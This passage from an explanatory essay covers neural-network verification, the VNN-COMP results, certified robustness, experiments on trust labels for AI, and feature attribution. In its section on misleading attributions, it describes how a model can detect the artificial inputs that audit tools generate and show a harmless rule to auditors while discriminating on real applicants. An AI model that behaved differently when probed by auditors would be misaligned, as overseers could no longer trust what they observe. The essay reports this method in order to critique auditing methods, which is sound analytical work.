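Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee about a single image, whereas most statistical guarantees are about a population. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier must recognise at least 95% of melanomas. If it recognises 97 out of 100 in a test, its true rate could still be as low as 92.4%, at 95% confidence. If it recognises 485 out of 500, also 97%, the lower limit is about 95.4%, which meets the requirement. For a pedestrian detector that may miss at most one person in 10,000, reaching the same confidence would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

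Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A clinic could take 99 past patients with known diagnoses and give each a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then takes the 95th smallest score, say 0.8. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.8 or less, which are those the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the new patient resembles the others, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the list contains it at least 95% of the time. This works for any model, but a bad model produces long lists.

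The 95% is an average across patients. If 90% of patients come from a clinic with a good camera, where the list is right 97% of the time, it could be right as little as 77% of the time for everyone else and the average would still be 95%. If the patients change, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new scores don't follow the same distribution as the old ones. A proof about a range of inputs has neither weakness, but it doesn't establish how often real inputs fall within that range.

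### What the tools can do in 2026

The best public measure of programs that verify neural networks is an annual contest called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The contest grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

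The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months.

These are the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

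| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: ten rules about turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts: robustness, monotonicity, if-then rules | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Filter for chatbot questions: same class for reworded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs: robustness | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
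| Photographs, VGG-16: robustness | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers: robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection, simplified YOLO: at least one correct box remains | – | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The first row shows how much the methods have improved. When researchers first checked those collision-avoidance networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems in less than two minutes each. Other problem sets covered power-grid limits and the stability of a controller for a small drone.

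A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest, and the winner settled all 18 of its problems, though some involved changing just one pixel. The vision transformers had about 1/2,000 as many parameters, but the winner failed to settle 77 of their 200 problems because transformers use operations that are harder to bound. These transformers had only two or three layers and were about 60% accurate. The largest language models are thousands of times bigger than VGG-16.

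Settling 94% of the problems does not mean that the tools could settle 94% of the questions a regulator might ask, because the people who propose the problems choose ones that are neither trivial nor hopeless and set the time limits. A problem also counts as settled when a tool finds that the network violates the property. On the traffic-sign problems, no tool proved robustness for a single image, although two of the three networks were at least 95% accurate on German signs.

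Networks that are easier to certify are usually less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen used certified training on several classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One classifier was 83.5% accurate, compared with more than 95% for ordinary training, and the verifier proved that it was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 on 66.0% of the test images. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of images, so the true share could be between 60% and 75%. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to about 35%.

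### Mistakes in the proofs

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The fourth-placed entrant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. The organisers can expose a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. ACT, another verifier, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner managed 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers, since its makers had removed nearly all the images with a known counterexample. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, so some of its 200 proofs may be false.

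Some test sets therefore have known answers. One of them, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks miss, and the winner erred on this test set. In the longer term, the organisers want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round every number, and close to a limit, rounding can decide whether the network complies. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes a rival's proof only if it meets the specification without any tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed reference system. This makes the result reproducible, but a different computer might still round differently.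 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead addresses the actual program, providing 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to whole networks, for testing verifiers.

### Choosing what to prove

Even with a perfect verifier, people would still have to choose the property, the threshold and the range. This is the hardest part, and nobody has a general method for any of these choices.

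The property to be proved is hard to specify because there is no formula, in terms of pixel values, for which images contain a pedestrian or a runway. Such a formula could do the detection itself, so the network would hardly be needed. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) calls such specifications for images and text impractical, "if not impossible", and gives this as the reason why research has centred on local robustness. Local robustness avoids the definition by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. But it covers only near-copies of that photograph, and unless the network is also required to label the original correctly, a network that never detects anybody counts as perfectly robust, because its output never changes.

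A specification also cannot require robustness at every image. Any image can be turned into any other through a series of tiny steps, so if no tiny step could change the label, all images would have the same label.

A model is easier to specify when its inputs have a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write rules about when to advise a turn. A lender can write similar rules about income and debt, and can also state some fairness properties.

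For images, researchers sometimes use a second network to turn meaningful quantities, such as distance, into pixels. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the verifier checks that another network estimates that distance correctly. The input is then a distance and four numbers for the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a lorry in fog if the generator never produces one.

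Thresholds are often chosen because they are convenient to verify. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes choosing ε by binary search, making it smaller if the property fails and larger if it holds, until the problem is hard enough to be interesting. This is sensible for comparing verifiers, but the resulting ε has nothing to do with safety. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) likewise searches for the strictest limit that each network passes. An engineer can use this to find which network is smoother, but not whether either is smooth enough to fly. A meaningful threshold would have to be based on the use, for example on how much the brightness of one car camera varies between two pictures of the same scene.

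The range can also be much smaller than it sounds. Another VNN-COMP set covers camera movement in indoor robotics, but only movements of roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A range can also be too large. For the chatbot filter, the makers converted each sentence and its rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around them. The network must put the whole box in one class, but much of the box may correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be points that no user's sentence could produce.

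Aviation regulators have tried to set requirements for the specification itself. Tambon and colleagues report that the FAA proposed three "overarching properties" as an alternative to its detailed software rules. One of them, intent, requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. This is the right requirement, but it came without clear criteria for meeting it, and by 2021 it had not been widely adopted.

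RBC Borealis recommends that everyone with a stake in the project help choose the thresholds, from the requirements stage onward. It also concedes that explaining a threshold to them is an unsolved problem. A hospital manager can judge "misses at most 5 melanomas in 100" but not "robust at 2/255".

### After a failed check

RBC Borealis says it is not clear what to do next if a model fails. The failure does not show whether the model is unable to meet both the safety and the business requirements or the specification is too strict.

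An engineer can start with a counterexample and run it on the version of the model that will go into the product, to rule out a rounding error. The engineer can then ask an expert in the field whether such an input could occur and whether the output is wrong.

The earlier model, y = x², could predict a car's braking distance relative to that at a reference speed. Braking distance rises roughly with the square of speed, so a car going 30% faster needs about 69% more distance. The model fails the robustness check because it correctly predicts this increase, and a model that passed would be dangerous, so the specification has to change. In a lending model, changing an applicant's recorded sex might move the predicted risk by two percentage points when the limit is half a point. The input is realistic and few people would defend the output, so in this case the model has to change.

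Other cases are less clear. If a 2% change in brightness flips the model's diagnosis of a lesion on which dermatologists disagree, both diagnoses are defensible. It may be best to leave the model and the specification unchanged and send such images to a doctor.

To change the model, developers can add the counterexamples to the training data, although this may only move the fault elsewhere. They can also train on the property itself, by translating the logical rule into a number that training can reduce. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) addresses the theory behind this method. Other options are to choose another kind of network or to forbid the model's use over the part of the range where it fails. RBC Borealis advises verifying a model after training but before the final accuracy test, because developers who change a model after that test can no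 longer trust the result.

Changing the specification is easier than changing the model, which makes it tempting. A developer who lowers the threshold until the model passes will always get a certificate. Loosening a specification can be right, as in the braking example, but the reason there comes from physics and would have been equally valid before the check. If the only reason to loosen the specification is that the model failed, the developer should change the model instead.

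An "unknown" result calls for a different response because it is not evidence of a fault. More computing time or tighter bounds may resolve it. If not, the developer can either retrain the network to make it easier to verify, probably losing some accuracy, or do without the proof.

### Whether certified robustness gives security

Certified robustness began as a defence against attackers, but *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that it does not yet protect deployed systems. One objection is that a certificate can show that a model's prediction for an image is stable without showing whether an attacker has altered the image.

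For example, a classifier with one input might label it "benign" below 0 and "malignant" above 0. A genuine image has the value −0.4, so no change smaller than 0.4 can alter its label. An attacker moves it by 1.0, to +0.6. The clinic receives only the altered image, and its software correctly certifies that no change smaller than 0.6 can alter the label "malignant", which gives the wrong label a larger certificate than the right one had.

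The certificate still helps if the clinic knows the attacker's limit. If no attacker can move an image by more than 0.5, a certificate of 0.6 on the received image proves that the original had the same label, because the original must lie within the certified distance. The example works only because the attacker moved the image by 1.0. So the dispute is largely about whether anyone can know the attacker's limit. Engineers can measure the limit for sensor noise or compression errors, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

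The *Position* paper also objects that the mathematical distance in a certificate does not match the changes that matter in practice. VGG-16 takes in 150,528 numbers per photograph. Raising each of them by one brightness level is invisible, but it amounts to a straight-line distance of 1.52, about twice the 0.75 that randomized smoothing could certify with 100 noisy copies. A sticker on a stop sign changes only a few pixels, but it changes them too much to be covered by a certificate with a limit of 2/255 per pixel. A certificate is still plausibly a useful minimum, because a network that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against visible ones, but this gives more reason to reject networks that fail than to trust those that pass.

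The paper also raises the concern of "security theater", in which people may hear "guaranteed" and assume protection against attacks in general. But an uncertified defence that has withstood every known attack may fail against a new one, while a valid certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented, as long as they stay within its limit. Because of that limit, certified robustness is more valuable against accidental disturbances of a known size than against an opponent who can choose a larger one.

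## Whether certification earns trust

RBC Borealis lists trust as a benefit of certification. That could mean that certification makes people trust models more, or that it makes them trust the right ones. Only the second is clearly a benefit, because people who trust a bad model more are worse off.

Trust is an attitude. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), following earlier research, defines it roughly as the belief that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Trustworthiness is a property of the system: how far it deserves to be relied on. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a model's advice or letting it decide. The three don't always occur together. For example, a patient may distrust a skin-lesion app but rely on it anyway because the nearest dermatologist is 200 km away.

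Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Users can't observe reliability directly, so they infer it from cues such as accuracy figures, brand names and certificates. A cue helps only if it is relevant and available, and users notice it and interpret it correctly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) places this assessment before calibration, because people who misjudge a system can match their trust to its reliability only by luck.

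An invented example shows why more trust can do harm. A doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, while model A gets 90 right and model B gets 60. She follows each model in half of its 100 cases, chosen at random, and decides the rest herself. She then gets 85 right with A and 70 with B, or 155 out of 200, compared with 160 if she had worked alone.

Now both models receive a label, and she follows each in 70% of cases. She gets 87 right with A and 66 with B, so her total falls to 153. If only A receives the label, and she follows A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, her total rises to 161. In a survey, labelling both models would look more successful, because it raised her trust in both.

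### Certificates as signals

One remedy for the market for lemons is signalling, in which a maker does something that reveals what it knows about its product. This works only if the maker of a bad product couldn't do the same or would find it too expensive.

Suppose a certificate lets a maker earn an extra €300,000. Certifying a good model costs €100,000, but a bad one would first need repairs that bring the total to €500,000. Only the maker of the good model applies, so buyers can treat the certificate as evidence of quality. If a lax certifier passes both models for €100,000, both makers apply and the certificate is no longer evidence of quality.

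A mathematical proof is hard to fake because nobody can correctly prove a false statement, however much they spend. Tausch and colleagues suggest that mathematical verification should be the signal least open to misuse because it takes so much time and computing power, but a rich company with a bad model can pay for computing. A proof can still mislead if the company proves something true but unimportant.

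Most people will never look at the evidence behind a certificate. Psychologists distinguish between weighing an argument carefully and responding to a cue that takes little effort, and people usually treat a label as such a cue. In Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research published by the British government, most participants needed only to know that a product was certified to trust it, though they wanted the issuer to be independent and expert. Users therefore have to decide whether to trust the certifier, which they may be no better able to judge than the model.

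### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. They used an existing Swiss label for digital services, which an organisation receives after outside auditors check 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

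Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated their trust in each and their willingness to use it, from 0 to 100. Then they learned about the label and rated both systems again, assuming each had received it.

With a label, average trust in high-stakes systems rose from 49.4 to 58.5 and willingness from 52.9 to 61.3. For low-stakes systems, trust rose from 66.7 to 73.3 and willingness from 71.5 to 76.2. All four increases were statistically significant. People still trusted labeled high-stakes systems less than unlabeled low-stakes ones.

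Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a stronger effect at high stakes. The average increases were larger there, but relative to the variation in individual responses, trust rose by about half a standard deviation at both high and low stakes. Only the increase in willingness to use the system differed clearly, at 0.48 standard deviations against 0.27.

The design also makes it easy to overestimate the effect. Everyone saw the label, so no group rated the systems twice without it. Between the two ratings, the survey asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 70.9% said yes. Those who did may have felt they should then raise their scores.

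de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI called MyJob decides who gets an interview. They rated on seven-point scales how competent they thought it was (cognitive trust), how far they felt it had goodwill and integrity (affective trust), and whether they would use such systems.

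In the first study, of 128 people, those who saw a simple label rated their cognitive trust 0.95 points higher and their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher. The second study, of 232 people, added a more detailed label listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by an expert group for the European Commission. The simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. The simple label therefore had more than twice the effect it had in the first study, although the label and the imaginary system were the same. Both studies recruited through social media and direct messages, which may partly explain the difference.

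The third study is better evidence because its sample was larger, at 846 people, and was recruited to resemble the British population. The detailed label raised cognitive trust by about 0.8 points, affective trust by about 1 and intention to use by 0.55. To test whether the stakes mattered, participants were randomly given either MyJob or a music recommender. The label's effect on trust and intention was about the same for both.

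De Almeida and colleagues have the stronger design on this point because their participants did not choose their own scenarios. But it is hard to raise the stakes of an imaginary decision. When asked how much the outcome would matter to them personally, participants rated the hiring system only 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the music recommender.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a label with three levels, drawn as a traffic light, rather than one that a product either has or lacks. Pfeuffer showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 German speakers. Each product had a red, yellow or green label, or none. Green products received the highest ratings for trust, acceptance and intention to use, and red ones the lowest. People would also pay more for products with a higher level. Advertising slogans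 made no difference, with or without a label.

The colours were not based on test results. Pfeuffer explained the same seven requirements to participants, but told them only that a product met the requirements overall to a low, intermediate or high degree. She gave no thresholds and no method for combining the seven, because she thinks objective criteria for such levels do not yet exist. The experiment shows that people understand a traffic-light label and act on it, even when they know almost nothing about how the colours were assigned.

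### Experiments in which they did not

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems, but trust did increase among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the idea that people transfer their trust from the certifier to the model, although people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general.

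Tausch and colleagues then compared a certificate with a mathematical proof. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and were about to invest some of it through an online bank. A financial adviser would put that money into a mix of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. The rest would stay in an account, where it would lose value to inflation and fees.

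Researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups had a robo-advisor called FinBot, a program that invests on a client's behalf. One was told nothing about FinBot's quality. Another read that TÜV, an organisation Germans know from car inspections, had certified that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot functioned correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser, Holger Müller, with certified training.

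In the descriptions of the quality checks, people in the certified group read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and those in the verified group read that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes.

After a simulated interview about their finances and preferences, participants typed in the amount they would invest, and then rated the adviser.

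| Adviser | People | Trust (1–5) | Dependability (1–7) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 129 | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 4.72 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a significant effect on trust, mistrust, perceived dependability or the amount invested. Trust was slightly lower in the certified and verified groups, but chance could explain the difference.

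The question in the paper's title is whether formal verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and the answer in its discussion is a tentative yes, based on a median amount that was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the other two. But a test based on ranks, which suits such lopsided data better than a comparison of averages, also found no significant difference (p = 0.417). Answers also tended to cluster at round amounts, such as €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people choosing differently can move the median a long way.

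The experiment does not rule out an effect of verification on investment. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spread, people might give a verified FinBot from €3,000 less to €12,000 more than one they know nothing about. An effect of several thousand euros would matter to a bank, and a study of this size could easily miss it.

Tausch and colleagues report a significant preference for the human over the robo-advisors taken together. But their test seems to cover only 257 people, exactly the combined size of the human group and the group given no information about FinBot. The average gap between the human and all three versions of FinBot is smaller, about €5,600 instead of €8,000.

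The checks did affect one rating. People with the verified FinBot rated their understanding of how it worked and its limits at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those who knew nothing about its quality. Nobody tested whether that understanding was correct. It would be worrying if people felt well informed because of a proof that few of them could follow.

### Why the results disagree

The two experiments differ most obviously in what participants read. De Almeida and colleagues described their label as a sign that experts had checked the system against criteria for being considered trustworthy, then asked people whether they trusted it, so it is unsurprising that the label made a difference. Tausch and colleagues told people what each check left out. Labels may raise trust less when they come with an honest account of their limits, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to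 be sure.

The comparison groups differed too. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, people without a label read that the system "has not received a certification label". That sounds negative, so part of the gap between the two groups could come from the wording lowering trust in the unlabelled system. Tausch and colleagues gave their comparison group no information.

A familiar issuer does not seem to be enough to earn trust. TÜV is a household name in Germany, but its certificate had no detectable effect, whereas the label for MyJob came from an unnamed foundation. Trust may depend on whether people think the issuer is competent to judge this kind of product, and inspecting cars is not much like inspecting investment software. TÜV has an AI laboratory, but it was not yet certifying AI systems when the experiment took place.

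Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals: a seal helps a site that people distrust but adds nothing once they trust it enough. This might explain why Scharowski and colleagues found larger average gains at high stakes, where trust started lower. It doesn't explain the conflicting results for FinBot and MyJob. Without a label, trust in each was about 54% of the way up its scale, so both had the same room for improvement.

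The traffic-light label probably produced clear results because Pfeuffer showed every participant all three colours. Someone who has just rated a green fridge has an obvious reason to rate a red one lower, but a shopper who sees a single certified product has nothing to compare it with. Graded labels also carry more information, since a yes-or-no certificate doesn't distinguish a product that barely passes from one that passes easily.

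### After people have used the system

All these participants rated systems they had never used, most of which did not exist. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a study with the same title, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Some had a certified system and some an uncertified one, and the systems also differed in reliability.

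Before use, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less inclined to watch for mistakes (3.67 compared with 3.87). After use, the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance, and the system's performance was by far the better predictor.

People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. A maker who certifies an unreliable product may therefore gain customers at first but lose their goodwill later.

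The certificate's one apparent benefit was that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This could matter because users who give up on a faulty system also lose its good answers. But the certificate may have made people follow all of the system's advice more often, including the wrong advice. OwnYourAI gives no figure for how often people followed wrong advice.

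People can correct their trust in a misleading certificate only if they find out about the system's errors. A patient who uses a skin-lesion app once and is told that a mole is harmless may not learn for years whether the app was right. In that case, the certificate's only effect on her is to raise her trust and lower her vigilance before she uses the app. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* notes that researchers have paid more attention to what makes people trust a system initially than to how they adjust their reliance after seeing it fail.

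Feedback can also mislead. In the last part of the FinBot experiment, half the participants heard that their investment had gained 10% a year over five imaginary years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Those with a gain rated their adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those with a loss at 3.42. The certificate and the proof had shifted the same rating by a few hundredths of a point.

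Tausch and colleagues consider this a mistake, because investment returns depend on much besides the adviser's quality. They are right that one result over five years is weak evidence. But participants had read that the loss was due to an unsuccessful strategy as well as the market, so it was reasonable for them to think somewhat less of whoever had chosen the strategy.

They had also expected a loss to damage trust more if the adviser was certified or verified. Trust fell after a loss with every type of adviser, and they found no clear difference in the size of the drop. This may not contradict the experiment with the bacteria, because a wrong identification is plainly the system's own error, whereas FinBot's certificate did not guarantee a profit.

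### What people take a label to mean

A label can mislead even if everything it certifies is true. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, an early seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers took it as a sign that the products were good.

The Swiss label carries a similar risk. When Scharowski and colleagues explained its criteria to their 12 interviewees, 11 said that "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". "Reliability" is even trickier, because one of its criteria is that the provider should keep the service running, and a diagnostic model can meet that criterion even if its diagnoses are often wrong.

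Several interviewees noticed that the label did not show how often the AI was right. One suggested requiring that it had been correct 99% of the time instead of 80%. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55.3% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 81.1% would rather use an AI that had it. So at least a quarter of the participants preferred the labelled AI without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns.

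Labels may be hard to explain better. In a study of seals by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants least understood the seal for mathematical verification, yet verification was what they most wanted. People seem to like the idea of a proof, and a statement such as "robust to changes of 2/255" would satisfy them, but they would not learn from it whether the model can recognise melanoma.

OwnYourAI also summarises a study of what experts and lay users want from certification. Both groups thought that certification of high-risk AI should be compulsory and specific to the setting, with real-world tests, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. The experts added that when AI supports a human decision, as in medicine, certifiers should assess how well the person and the AI perform together. For example, Model A is 90% accurate on its own, but the invented doctor above gets 85 or 87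 cases right with it, depending on how often she follows it.

### Trusting the right systems

Nearly all these experiments can test only whether certification increases trust. The researchers invented the systems and assigned labels at random, so labelled systems deserved no more trust than unlabelled ones. Where they also varied reliability, as with the bacteria, the certificate did not indicate which system was reliable. A real certificate should indicate this to be worth issuing.

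In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, a label on one AI system lowered people's trust in another that had none. Everyone rated the same unlabelled AI. People who had a labelled system to compare it with gave it 3.92 for cognitive trust, while those who had seen no label on either system gave it 4.21. Their intention to use the unlabelled AI was also lower when the other system had a label, by about the same amount.

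Pfeuffer's participants were more generous, rating products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, even though they saw labelled and unlabelled products mixed together. She calls this a bias and argues for compulsory graded labels. But without other information, it is sensible to assume an unlabelled product is average, and this is a mistake only if unlabelled products are better or worse than average.

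Whether people should distrust an uncertified system depends on how many makers apply for certification. In a hypothetical market of 100 systems, 60 are good and the certifier never passes a bad one. If only 10 of the good systems are certified, 50 of the other 90 are good, or 56%. That is close to the 60% for all systems, so a missing certificate is almost no reason for distrust. If 55 of the good systems are certified, only 5 of the other 45 are good, or 11%, and people should avoid uncertified systems. Distrusting them can therefore be unfair in the first years of a voluntary scheme but correct later. Compulsory labels would remove the guesswork, as Pfeuffer says, if someone could define the levels.

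The simulated market that Erlei and colleagues built comes closest to testing whether people trust the right systems, because its systems differed in quality and the information provided helped to identify the better ones. Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems but did not make them delegate more often, so a survey of trust in AI might have shown no effect. However, participants saw a score and did not have to judge a certifier's competence or honesty.

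In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of general trust ratings to measure calibration without evidence of how the system performs. They had 418 people in Britain each evaluate 15 skin-lesion cases with the help of an AI and a financial incentive, and separated the effects of participants' expectations from those of their experience. An experiment on certificates could use a similar method. Researchers could give participants models that had passed or failed a real certification scheme, show only half of the participants the certification results, and count how often each group followed correct and wrong advice. None of the label experiments did this.

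The choice of participants also matters, because many people affected by a model, such as hospital patients and pedestrians, have little or no say in choosing it. Tausch and colleagues suggest testing professionals, such as those who buy robo-advisors for banks, because they have the expertise to understand what a proof or a certificate covers. A purchasing manager who reads the conditions attached to a certificate could protect thousands of patients or clients who have never heard of it, whether or not it increases their trust.

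## Whether certification explains a model's decisions

RBC Borealis also says that certification improves explainability. This claim could mean any of four things, which are easiest to tell apart from the viewpoint of a borrower a bank has turned down.

- Explaining the certificate means telling her which property the model has, to what threshold and for which applicants.
- Explaining the model means telling her how it generally arrives at a risk, for example that missed payments count for more than income.
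- Explaining the decision means telling her why the model predicted a high risk in her case.
- Certifying an explanation means checking that the reasons she receives describe what the model computed. Researchers call such an explanation faithful.

RBC Borealis argues only for explaining the certificate, since it refers to the model's properties, but readers can easily take "explainability" to cover the model and its decisions too. In the FinBot experiment, a proof of correctness likewise made people feel they understood the program better, although the proof doesn't describe how the program chooses investments.

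Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, treat explanations as a means to certification, since explanations let auditors inspect which inputs influence a model's decisions. This is more plausible than the idea that certification explains those decisions, although they warn that explanations can also create a false sense of understanding.

### What a certificate tells a refused borrower

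Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%, and an outside body has certified that changing an applicant's recorded sex moves the prediction by at most half a percentage point. If a woman's predicted risk is 12%, the bank would also have refused a man with the same record, because his predicted risk would have been at least 11.5%. The certificate rules out her sex as the reason for the refusal. If her predicted risk is 10.3%, a man with the same record might have come out at 9.8% and got the loan, so the certificate doesn't rule out her sex as the reason. She doesn't learn what raised her predicted risk in either case.

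The applicant can conclude this much from the certificate only because it covers every applicant within stated limits. She could conclude less from a certificate about a rate, because a model that is right about at least 90 of 100 applicants could still be wrong about her.

### How feature attribution works

The usual way to explain a single decision is feature attribution, which divides the prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

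Suppose the bank compares the borrower with a reference applicant who has a long credit history, uses little of her card limit and has a predicted risk of 5%. The borrower has a short history and has used most of her limit, and her predicted risk is 19%. The bank also runs the model on the reference applicant with one feature at a time changed to match the borrower's. Her predicted risk is 7% when only the history is changed and 9% when only the card use is changed.

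SHAP changes the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect. If history changes first, it adds 2 points and card use then adds 12. If card use changes first, it adds 4 points and history then adds 10. On average, history adds 6 points and card use adds 8, which together make up the whole gap of 14. Ten features can change in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

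These figures are shares of a gap, but they are easily misread as the effect of a change. If the borrower paid down her card, her risk would fall by 12 points, to 7%, not by 8 points.

Another popular method, LIME, makes many randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. It then gives the weights in that formula as the explanation.

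### How attributions can mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this difference. The lender trains a detector to distinguish real applications from artificial ones. The model then uses a discriminatory rule on the real ones and a harmless rule on the rest.

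They tried this on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants. The discriminatory rule considered only the applicant's sex, and the harmless one only loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of test applicants. SHAP was harder to mislead, but it still no longer ranked sex first for 85% of them. The version built to mislead LIME made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory model, while the one built to mislead SHAP matched it for only 80% of applicants.

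An auditor who ignored the explanations and compared approval rates for men and women would have noticed the discrimination immediately. In this case, a certificate based on the model's decisions would have been better evidence than an explanation.

Attributions can also mislead even when everyone is honest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose attributions are complete and linear, as those of SHAP and the related method Integrated Gradients are. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

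Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone, the average prediction is 10%, and a 35-year-old woman has a predicted risk of 15%. Completeness requires an attribution of +5 percentage points for age. She could get this attribution from a model in which risk rises steadily with age, or from one in which it peaks at 30 and is already falling at 35. She may conclude that her risk will rise as she gets older, but she can't tell from the attribution whether it will rise or fall.

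Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any model family about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. Suppose a rule uses attributions to judge whether raising a feature raises or lowers a model's prediction. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for models where the prediction rises, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models where the prediction falls. Guessing "rises" at random 80% of the time would do equally well. The same holds for judging whether a model depends on a feature at all.

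This is a worst-case result, and the attributions are correct for a linear model. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, they found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at both tasks. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tables of data, but none did on images.

The proposed remedy is to define the question and run the model repeatedly. A bank that wants to know whether €1,000 less debt would have changed its decision can rerun the model with the lower figure and compare the two decisions.

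### The case for models that need no explanation

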